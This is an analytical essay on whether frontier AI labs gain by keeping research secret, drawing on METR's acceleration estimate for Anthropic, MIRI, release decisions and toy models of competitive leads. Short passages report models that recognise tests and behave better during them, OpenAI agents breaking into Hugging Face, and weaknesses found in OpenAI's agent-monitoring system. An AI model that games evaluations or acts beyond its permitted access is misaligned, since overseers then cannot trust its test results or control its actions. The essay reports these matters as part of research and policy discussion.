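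METR's review also suggests a compromise in which a lab invites a few critics in under a confidentiality agreement, much as GCHQ pays academics to work on its problems. This preserves most of the exclusion benefit, but a handful of reviewers will miss things that a whole field might notice, and the lab controls what they may publish. When METR released its own estimate of the acceleration, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so other outsiders can't easily check the estimate.

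### Where tests give weak answers

Experiments can replace outside critics only when they measure the right thing. A benchmark stops doing this if its questions and answers have leaked into the training data, because the model may reproduce answers from that data instead of working them out. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that such leaks might have inflated Chinchilla's scores on some language tests, since it was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, and they gave more weight to other tests. A lab can search its own training data for leaked questions more easily than outsiders can. But outsiders can write questions the lab has never seen, and they have less reason to hope for a high score.

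Testing can easily miss rare failures. Suppose a lab tries 10,000 conversations and the model never gives dangerous advice. The true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, because at that rate the lab would have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. If customers have ten million conversations a day, the model could give dangerous advice 3,000 times a day. Customers will report some of these cases, so even a lab with secret methods gets a good deal of outside testing for the models it sells, but it gets none for models it uses only internally.

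Safety against deliberate misuse is the property most like the strength of a cipher. A lab can show that its model resists every trick its staff have tried, but not that it will resist a trick they haven't thought of. Some models can also recognise a test and behave better during it. When that happens, the lab learns little from repeating the same kind of test.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) compares demands for openness in AI with the computer security field's rejection of "security by obscurity", the idea that hiding how a system works is enough to protect it. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy steals its design. Today many companies pay strangers to find holes in their software. The reasoning, which specialists often summarise as "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are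 shallow", is that flaws are easier to find when more people look for them.

Hall and colleagues accept that hiding a design makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on it because an organisation that does so may feel safer than it is and miss flaws that others would have found. Openness also has limits. They cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that public code is safer only if people study it and the developers fix what they find. Security researchers also usually report a flaw privately and publish it after a delay, so that the developer has time to repair it.

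The comparison with ciphers fits a frontier lab's safety measures better than its training methods. A cipher's designer can publish the design and lose little, because a secret key still protects the messages. A lab that publishes a cheaper way to train models gives away what it wanted to protect. But it could show outsiders how it trains a model to refuse dangerous requests while keeping its other methods private. This still carries some risk, because a model trained to resist one trick may still be vulnerable to a similar one, whereas a software company can often fix a flaw with one small change.

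### Secret theory at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, tried secrecy in a field with very little experimental feedback. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. MIRI did this for non-commercial reasons. It worried that its ideas might help others build dangerous AI sooner, and it wanted its researchers to explore ideas without first considering whether each was safe to share.

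Much of MIRI's work concerned basic questions about how to build an AI system whose reasoning people could understand and direct. Staff did some programming, but no benchmark could show whether they were getting closer to an answer. They had to judge that for themselves, with few outsiders able to help.

In 2017 MIRI began the research programme behind the policy. In December 2020 it announced that the programme had largely failed, and its leaders no longer had enough hope in the work to keep it as their main effort. They took nearly four years to reach that view, whereas a lab may learn within weeks that a training method is disappointing.

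Secrecy did not necessarily cause the failure. The problem was extremely hard, and MIRI's earlier, published research had not solved it either. Outside critics might have persuaded MIRI to stop sooner, or they might have misunderstood unfamiliar ideas and wasted its researchers' time. Because most of the work remains unpublished, outsiders still can't judge whether it contained a mistake they could have corrected.

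## Does AI that does research make isolation cheaper?

AI agents now write code, run experiments and suggest ideas at frontier labs. A lab with good agents may need less help from outsiders and fewer staff who know its secrets. Its best agents may also run on a model that no rival has. All of this would reduce the drawbacks of secrecy, but agents need a lot of computing power and can't yet do everything that people do.

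### What agents can replace

Suppose coding takes up half of researchers' time and agents make it five times faster. Work that took 100 hours now takes 60, so 600 researchers can do what 1,000 did before. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking a secret in a given year, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one leak falls from 63% to 45%. Even if coding took no time, the lab would need 500 people, and the chance would be 39%.

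A lab also doesn't have to pay an agent extra for not publishing, and an agent can't take what it has learned to a competitor. But so far the labs have not used agents to shrink their staff. OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown very fast, probably because a lab that gets more from each researcher would rather do more research than employ fewer people.

Agents can probably replace some outside contributions better than others. They are well suited to speeding up a standard calculation, because a quick test shows whether the new code gives the same answer in less time. Original ideas may be harder. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers. Fifteen of them distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral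 student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data. If that is right, agents are worst at replacing the outside ideas that a lab would most regret missing, such as the transformer.

Agents that run on the same model may also make the same mistakes. If ten independent reviewers each have a 50% chance of spotting an error, all ten will miss it about once in 1,000 times. Ten copies of one model might miss it nearly as often as a single copy. A lab that relies on its own agents for criticism could therefore overlook an error that a few outsiders would have caught.

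A good supply of ideas doesn't help much if the lab has no spare chips to test them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists in many fields, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and high demand for checking what AI produces. The scientists also said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. AI may therefore make outsiders more productive too, in which case a secretive lab would lose more by shutting them out.

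### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up a lab's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but gave it free use of its models.

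METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with their rise between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
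| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI assistance caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life". Anthropic therefore still needs its best researchers and probably benefits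 from good ideas published elsewhere.

The acceleration is harder to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A rival that can't see those models may underestimate how quickly Anthropic is moving.

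METR's figures are still better evidence than staff impressions of their own productivity. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of judging such things accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what question Anthropic's staff had answered and how long they had spent on it.

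### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it took out most of the key evidence. The company said it wanted to keep rivals from using its confidential information to speed up their work. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, details of what was holding research back, and some intermediate measurements.

This suggests that a lab may have good reason to hide which problems it has solved, as well as its training methods. A rival that learned Anthropic had got past an obstacle could devote more of its experiments to the same problem. OpenAI gave its competitors a similar clue when it released its first reasoning model.

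The redactions also made the assessment less convincing, because METR could state its main conclusions but not show much of the evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report, but argued that Congress should demand to see the full version. A lab that hides evidence on a matter of public concern may therefore face legal and political pressure to disclose it.

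Anthropic's August risk report shows why outsiders might want that evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, from which METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

### Why did Google report no speed-up?

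A month before METR's assessment, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a different conclusion about Google DeepMind. It found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of the work. AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal measure of its models' capabilities had risen at a steady rate.

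At the end of November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in DeepMind's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements could both be true. Other sources of progress may have been contributing less, so that AI help kept the pace steady instead of increasing it. The lab may also have started to speed up after it collected the data for its October report. And a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

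Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling about every month. At that rate, use would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace can't last long. The figure also doesn't measure how much the agents help, since a researcher who uses twice as much computing power on them may save only a few more minutes.

Much of the disagreement between the companies' figures comes from these differences in measurement. METR compared the growth of benchmark scores, Google considered the whole process of developing a model, and Epoch AI looked at usage. Anthropic may also be getting more out of its agents than Google is. But the lowest of METR's alternative estimates, 1.1, would be hard to distinguish from the steady progress Google reported.

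If Google is right about its own research, its agents have not yet made outside ideas much less valuable to it. If METR is right about Anthropic, secrecy has become more attractive to the company, because an internal model that speeds up research gives Anthropic a large advantage while rivals lack one. But if every lab speeds up, secrets will lose their value sooner, because rivals might work out in two months a method that once would have taken them four.

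### Can agents keep secrets?

Agents could make compartments less of a hindrance to research. An agent with access to every team's results could warn a researcher that a planned experiment would repeat an old one, without revealing anything else. But such an agent would be as tempting a target for spies as a person who kept a register of every experiment, so a lab with strict security would have to limit what the agent could read.

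Companies also have trouble controlling their agents. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents, and found weaknesses in the version it was using up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use. A lab that runs thousands of agents may therefore spend less on vetting people but more on monitoring the agents.

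### Will labs keep their best models to themselves?

Field and colleagues asked their interviewees whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on things such as the company or government action.

| Why companies would keep them internal | Interviews | Why companies would release them | Interviews |
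|---|---|---|---|
| Release would help competitors | 12 | They need revenue and investment | 10 |
| Serving customers uses scarce chips | 10 | Governments may intervene | 7 |
| Others could misuse or copy them | 6 | Their business or culture favours release | 6 |
| | | Customers have expertise that labs lack | 4 |
| | | The secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before most of the progress that METR measured. The team invited 182 researchers, and the 25 who agreed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten came through personal contacts or recommendations. The participants' reasons are therefore more useful than the exact split. The paper's abstract gives a higher count, 17 of 25, for what seems to be a broader expectation that companies or governments will increasingly reserve such systems for themselves.

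Several interviewees pointed out that a company has options between full release and complete secrecy. One expected labs to train a very strong model, keep it private and distil it into cheaper models for customers. A company can also choose who gets access first. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reports that Google took this approach in September 2026. Limited access brings in some outside testing and gives rivals fewer chances to copy the model through its answers.

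### What an internal model costs

A lab can use a model for its own research while also selling access to it. Withholding the model helps only because rivals can't use or distil it, and because the lab's own researchers can use the chips that would have served customers. One interviewee guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. If so, a lab short of chips could easily gain more by using them itself than by selling access.

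But sales also pay for chips. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the part of 2026 he had data for, it was growing eightfold a year, or doubling every four months. A company that held back its best model for four months might still get some of that growth, since customers would keep buying its older models, but it could lose a lot of money to a competitor with a better product.

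An invented example shows how this could cancel out the advantage. Suppose a leading lab makes two months' worth of progress each month, measured at the old pace, and its rival makes one and a half. After six months the leader has made 12 months of progress and the rival 9, so the lead has grown by three months. If the leader sells its model and the rival's pace rises to 1.9, the lead grows by only 0.6 months. But if sales pay for enough extra chips to raise the leader's pace to 2.4, the leader keeps its customers and its lead again grows by three months.

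A lab that keeps a model internal gives up customers' feedback as well as their money. Customers try a model on tasks its makers would never think of, and their complaints and conversations help the lab improve it. One interviewee from a frontier lab said that companies have far less expertise in every other field than in AI. A lab can invite outsiders to test an internal model instead, but Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

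Sometimes the lab may have little choice but to withhold a model. Press reports in November 2026 described lab staff who doubted that their companies could release their strongest models. If a model is too dangerous to sell, the lab loses the revenue because of the danger, so keeping its training methods secret doesn't reduce sales any further.

### When the insiders' advantage would grow

Buck and Anders estimate that inside information gave people at AI companies about two and a half months of foresight. They expect this advantage to shrink when competition is close and to grow if one company gets far ahead.

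The advantage would shrink only if several labs had models of similar strength and urgently needed revenue. None of them could then afford to hold back a model for long, and outsiders could soon buy a model close to the best. Labs with similar agents would also probably make similar discoveries, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when they separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

For an isolated lab's lead to grow, its internal model would have to speed up research much more than any model its rivals could build or buy. The lab would also need enough chips to test the extra ideas, and investors willing to pay for those chips while its best model earned nothing. Its methods would have to stay secret long enough for each new model to help build the next before competitors caught up. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from speeding up further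 over the next year, so it is possible for such a lead to grow.

In late 2026 the competition still looks close. The best open-weight models are only a few months behind on general tests, and the leading American companies depend heavily on customers and investors to pay for their chips. METR's estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, so it can't show whether Anthropic is advancing faster than OpenAI or Google.

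## Does a secretive lab lose more than the rivals it shuts out?

A secretive lab usually loses less than its rivals at first. Secrecy slows the lab a little every month, but it sets rivals back as soon as new findings stop reaching them. The lab therefore tends to gain ground for a while and then lose it. How long the gain lasts depends on how much the rivals rely on the lab's findings and whether they become secretive too.

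### A simple model of the lead

Suppose secrecy slows a lab's research by a fraction f, and rivals learn each finding d months later than if the lab had published it. Over H months the lab loses fH months of progress. Its rivals fall back by d months, but only once, because after the initial gap the findings reach them at the old rate, just later. The lab's lead therefore changes by

d − fH

If f is 10% and d is 3 months, the lead grows by 1.8 months in a year, and the gain is gone after 30 months. These figures, like the others in the table, are only illustrative.

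| Slowdown (f) | Extra delay for rivals (d) | Change in lead after 12 months | After 24 months | Gain gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 months | +2.4 | +1.8 | 60 months |
| 10% | 3 months | +1.8 | +0.6 | 30 months |
| 20% | 3 months | +0.6 | −1.8 | 15 months |
| 10% | 1 month | −0.2 | −1.4 | 10 months |

The last row may be more realistic than it looks. If rivals need four months to work out a secret method but would have needed three to copy a published one, d is one month.

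The lab also has to use its lead while it lasts. If it published everything after two years, its rivals would soon make up the three months they had lost, but the lab would not get back its own 2.4 months. Secrecy would have been worthwhile only if the lab had won customers or raised money in the meantime.

In the model so far, rivals' progress does not depend on the lab's. If half of their progress comes from the lab's findings, a 10% slowdown at the lab slows them by 5%. The lab then loses only 0.05 months of lead each month, so its gain is 2.4 months after a year and lasts for 60 months. The gain would never disappear against a rival that only copies. But a lab that slowed down because its imitators had slowed too could still lose to a competitor that does its own research.

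The gain is smaller if the lab would have learned from its rivals. Suppose they would have improved its methods and published the results, and losing those improvements slows the lab by another 5%. Its lead then grows by only 1.2 months in a year, and the gain is gone after 20 months. If the rivals already keep their improvements to themselves, the lab loses nothing in this way, so one lab's secrecy reduces what the next lab would lose by becoming secretive.

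### Leaders and followers

A lab that is six months behind mostly discovers things the leader already knows. Hiding them can't delay the leader, so d is close to zero. If secrecy slows the lab's own research by 10%, it falls another 1.2 months behind each year. It has more reason to hide its work from other followers, which may be its closest competitors.

Publishing also helps a follower more than the leader, since papers and free models can bring recruits and users to a little-known company. The leader needs the attention less, has more findings worth hiding, and would learn less from what others did with them.

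Secrecy also favours large labs over small ones. Bostrom argues that if a field is completely closed, and each group has to make every discovery itself, a group's chance of winning rises faster than its size. Suppose success takes three discoveries. A small lab has a 20% chance of making each one, and a lab twice as big has a 40% chance. The small lab makes all three 0.8% of the time and the big one 6.4%, which is eight times as often. If two of the three were public, the big lab would be only twice as likely to succeed.

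But a strong position doesn't always favour closing. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a developer that licenses its model to a company building a product on it. The developer knows that a competitor will soon enter the market. If it shares more documentation and tools, its customer can build a better product but can also switch to the competitor more easily. The customer also gains experience with the developer's model, which makes switching less attractive.

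If that experience is worth little, the developer can't profitably keep the customer, so it shares everything and charges a high fee while it can. If the experience is worth more, the developer keeps the high fee but shares less, to stop the customer from leaving. If it is worth a great deal, the developer cuts the fee and shares more again, because the customer will probably stay anyway. A company with loyal customers may therefore be more open than one afraid of losing them. This economic model covers help with using a finished AI system, so it applies less to training methods, which would help a competitor much more directly.

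### What companies have done

The broad pattern fits the idea that followers share more than leaders do. Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their best models closed. OpenAI released its gpt-oss open-weight models in 2025, but not the weights of its flagship models.

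Meta fits this pattern less well. It offered the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing the weights. At the time, Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Chan (2026), *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*. In August it released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer. In September its AI chief said that a new version of Muse Spark had brought the company closer to OpenAI and Anthropic, but Meta would not say whether it would release the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*).

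Meta therefore closed its best model while it was behind and opened a large one as it caught up, nearly the opposite of what the theoretical model predicts. Mark Zuckerberg's August essay in favour of open source fits a follower's interests better. He defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and that principle is more useful to a company trying to catch up.

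Alibaba also became more closed while under pressure. It had long released the weights of many Qwen models but kept the largest, the Max series, private. Early in 2026, several Chinese rivals overtook Qwen at coding. Managers were already questioning the cost of open models. In *China's Alibaba shifts towards revenue over open-source AI*, the Financial Times quotes a person familiar with the company's strategy as saying that open source "doesn't provide value for the cloud business". Alibaba then released three closed models in three days. OODA Loop's *Alibaba Unveils Third Closed-Source AI Model in Focus on Profit* contrasts this with MiniMax and DeepSeek, which open their models to attract users.

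In August, about two weeks after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, Alibaba changed course again and released the weights of a Max-size model for the first time. The model, Qwen3.8, has 2.4 trillion parameters. According to *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*, a Chinese news report from 腾讯科技, the free version handles only text, while Alibaba kept image input and built-in tools for its cloud customers. Companies that sell access to AI models also need Alibaba's permission to use Qwen3.8 commercially if their group's annual revenue exceeds $50 million. These terms let Alibaba attract developers without giving its large cloud competitors a free product.

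DeepSeek has made openness depend directly on how a model compares with others. Under a policy it published on 3 December 2026, it rates each new model on four kinds of danger, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the three levels:

- A model weaker than the best open-weight model can go through the standard release process.
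- One that matches the best open-weight model, but not the leading closed ones, needs extra safety tests and approval from an ethics committee.
- One that reaches the level of the leading closed models needs an analysis showing that it is safely below critical thresholds.

DeepSeek gives safety as its reason, but a company protecting a new lead might adopt much the same rule. If DeepSeek also stops describing its training methods in its research papers as it reaches the frontier, competition will look like a bigger part of the explanation.

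Chinese companies may also be open partly because their government wants them to be. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that Xi Jinping called in July for China to encourage open source, but called for security and control in the same speech. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

These cases mostly concern the release of weights, not training methods. Alibaba released Qwen3.8's weights but disclosed much less about how it trained the model than Moonshot had about Kimi K3. The cases show that a company's commercial plans can affect whether it releases weights as much as its rank does, but they are weaker evidence about when it will hide its methods.

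### When every lab goes quiet

A lab that gains by keeping its research secret may still end up worse off if the other labs do the same. The table assumes two equal labs and uses the earlier figures of a 10% slowdown and a three-month delay. It shows how much progress one of the labs makes in a year, measured in months at the old pace.

| | The other lab publishes | The other lab keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
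| This lab publishes | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| This lab keeps quiet | 10.8 | 7.8 |

If only one lab keeps quiet, it makes 10.8 months of progress while the other makes 9, so it leads by 1.8 months. If both keep quiet, neither leads, and each makes 7.8 months of progress instead of 12. Yet neither wants to be the first to publish again, because it would fall 1.8 months behind.

In this example, secrecy always slows a lab's own progress, by 1.2 months a year. A lab chooses it only if it cares about being ahead, and about the near future, because after 30 months even a lab that was the only one keeping secrets would have lost its advantage. So labs that expect the race to end within a year or two are the most likely to get stuck in mutual secrecy.

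The main counterargument is that profits from secret methods pay for research, an idea Bostrom traces to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. If a law or custom made every lab publish, each would earn less from its discoveries and might spend less on making them. But labs would also waste less effort repeating one another's work. Bostrom concludes that such a rule could speed up or slow down AI research.

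He is more optimistic about a single lab becoming more open, because the other labs can still profit from their own secrets. His best guess is that the lab's openness would speed up progress in the field, especially if it shares theory or better research methods rather than a product that competes with commercial ones. But he notes that in a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul, free research can sometimes discourage so much private research that growth falls.

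The profits from secrecy would have to be large to make up for a 10% slowdown. The secret in the earlier example, worth $54 million a month, would bring in $162 million a quarter, about 3% of the $5.6 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. Even if 3% more compute meant 3% more progress, a lab would need several such secrets at once. And if every leading lab hides equally good methods, competition for customers may remove much of the extra profit. Secrecy would still protect the labs from smaller companies that might otherwise copy their methods cheaply.

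A lab might avoid much of the harm by being open early and secretive later, an option Bostrom also considers. In the simple model, a lab that knew when its lead would matter most should become secretive only three months beforehand. It would gain 2.7 months, compared with 1.8 if it had done so a year before. In practice nobody knows the date, and strong security can take years to set up. Bostrom adds that a lab that keeps the option of becoming secretive can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Outside developers who expect the lab to become secretive may also put less work into its tools.

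### Can rivals catch up with what stays public?

Even if the leading labs hide their best findings, some progress will reach everyone, because universities publish, researchers change jobs and chips get cheaper. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines whether that progress is enough for a developer with a fixed budget to catch up with one that spends more every year.

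The answer depends on effective compute, which is the compute a developer buys multiplied by the gains from better chips and methods. If shared progress triples everyone's effective compute each year and the leader also triples its spending each year, the leader's effective compute grows ninefold annually. The leader pulls ahead at first. But avoidable loss, the part of a model's error that better training can remove, falls more slowly as it approaches zero, so the leader eventually has little left to gain and the follower catches up.

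The next table shows the difference in avoidable loss if both start at 1. It uses a common estimate, cited in the paper, that halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute. The growth rates are invented, except for 1.3, which is Barnett's estimate of the yearly growth in computing capacity per dollar.

| Yearly growth in the follower's effective compute | Gap after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
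|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (methods and chips both improve) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 1.3 times (only chips improve) | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| None | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Fogelson and colleagues accept that secret methods could slow the follower substantially, but they argue that it will catch up in the long run as long as some progress in methods is still shared. By the paper's mathematics, cheaper chips alone would eventually be enough, though in this example that would take many decades. A follower that needs customers this year can't wait that long, and a lab's secrets can be worth keeping even if its lead is temporary.

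A lab that trails the leader catches up only at skills that have an upper limit. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a supercomputer no longer has an advantage against human players. But the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete may have no limit, and by that measure the leader's advantage keeps growing. The leader's larger budget would keep it ahead even if it published its methods, so secrecy would only add to its lead.

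Some contests also reward being only slightly better. If a government gives a contract to whichever company has the best model, a secret that preserves a tiny lead could be worth the whole contract.

### One national project

In the extreme case, a government would merge its leading labs into one project whose researchers shared everything with one another and nothing with outsiders. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this possibility for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

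The main advantage of a single project would be pooled computing power. It would also bring together researchers who now hide their results from each other, so they would repeat fewer experiments. But Forethought expects more bureaucracy and possibly less innovation, because fewer teams would be trying different approaches. Competitors also expose each other's mistakes, as when DeepMind publicly corrected OpenAI's rule for choosing the size of a model. Inside a single project, a colleague would have had to make that correction.

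The effect on security is also unclear. One project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew very large, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate labs had. A government could also pay for stronger security at several companies without merging them.

China might respond by merging its own labs, which could cancel out the benefit of pooling Western ones. Suppose pooling makes Western research 50% faster, but security and bureaucracy then slow it by 30%. The project would be only 5% faster than the separate labs were (1.5 × 0.7 = 1.05). If China sped up by 20% in response, the project's lead would shrink by 0.15 months every month. A three-month delay in China's access to the project's findings would offset only the first 20 months of that loss.

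High costs alone probably won't force the labs to merge. Forethought points out that if AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. Its best guess is that a single project would be bad on balance, but mainly because it would concentrate power, which is more of a danger to society than to the project.

Forethought also suggests a compromise: the project would only pretrain and safety-test models, and several companies would then adapt and sell them. That would preserve competition in post-training and bring back some of the outside ideas that a closed project loses. A government could also keep its military uses of AI secret and leave the rest of the industry open, as it does with jet engines and many other technologies used in weapons.
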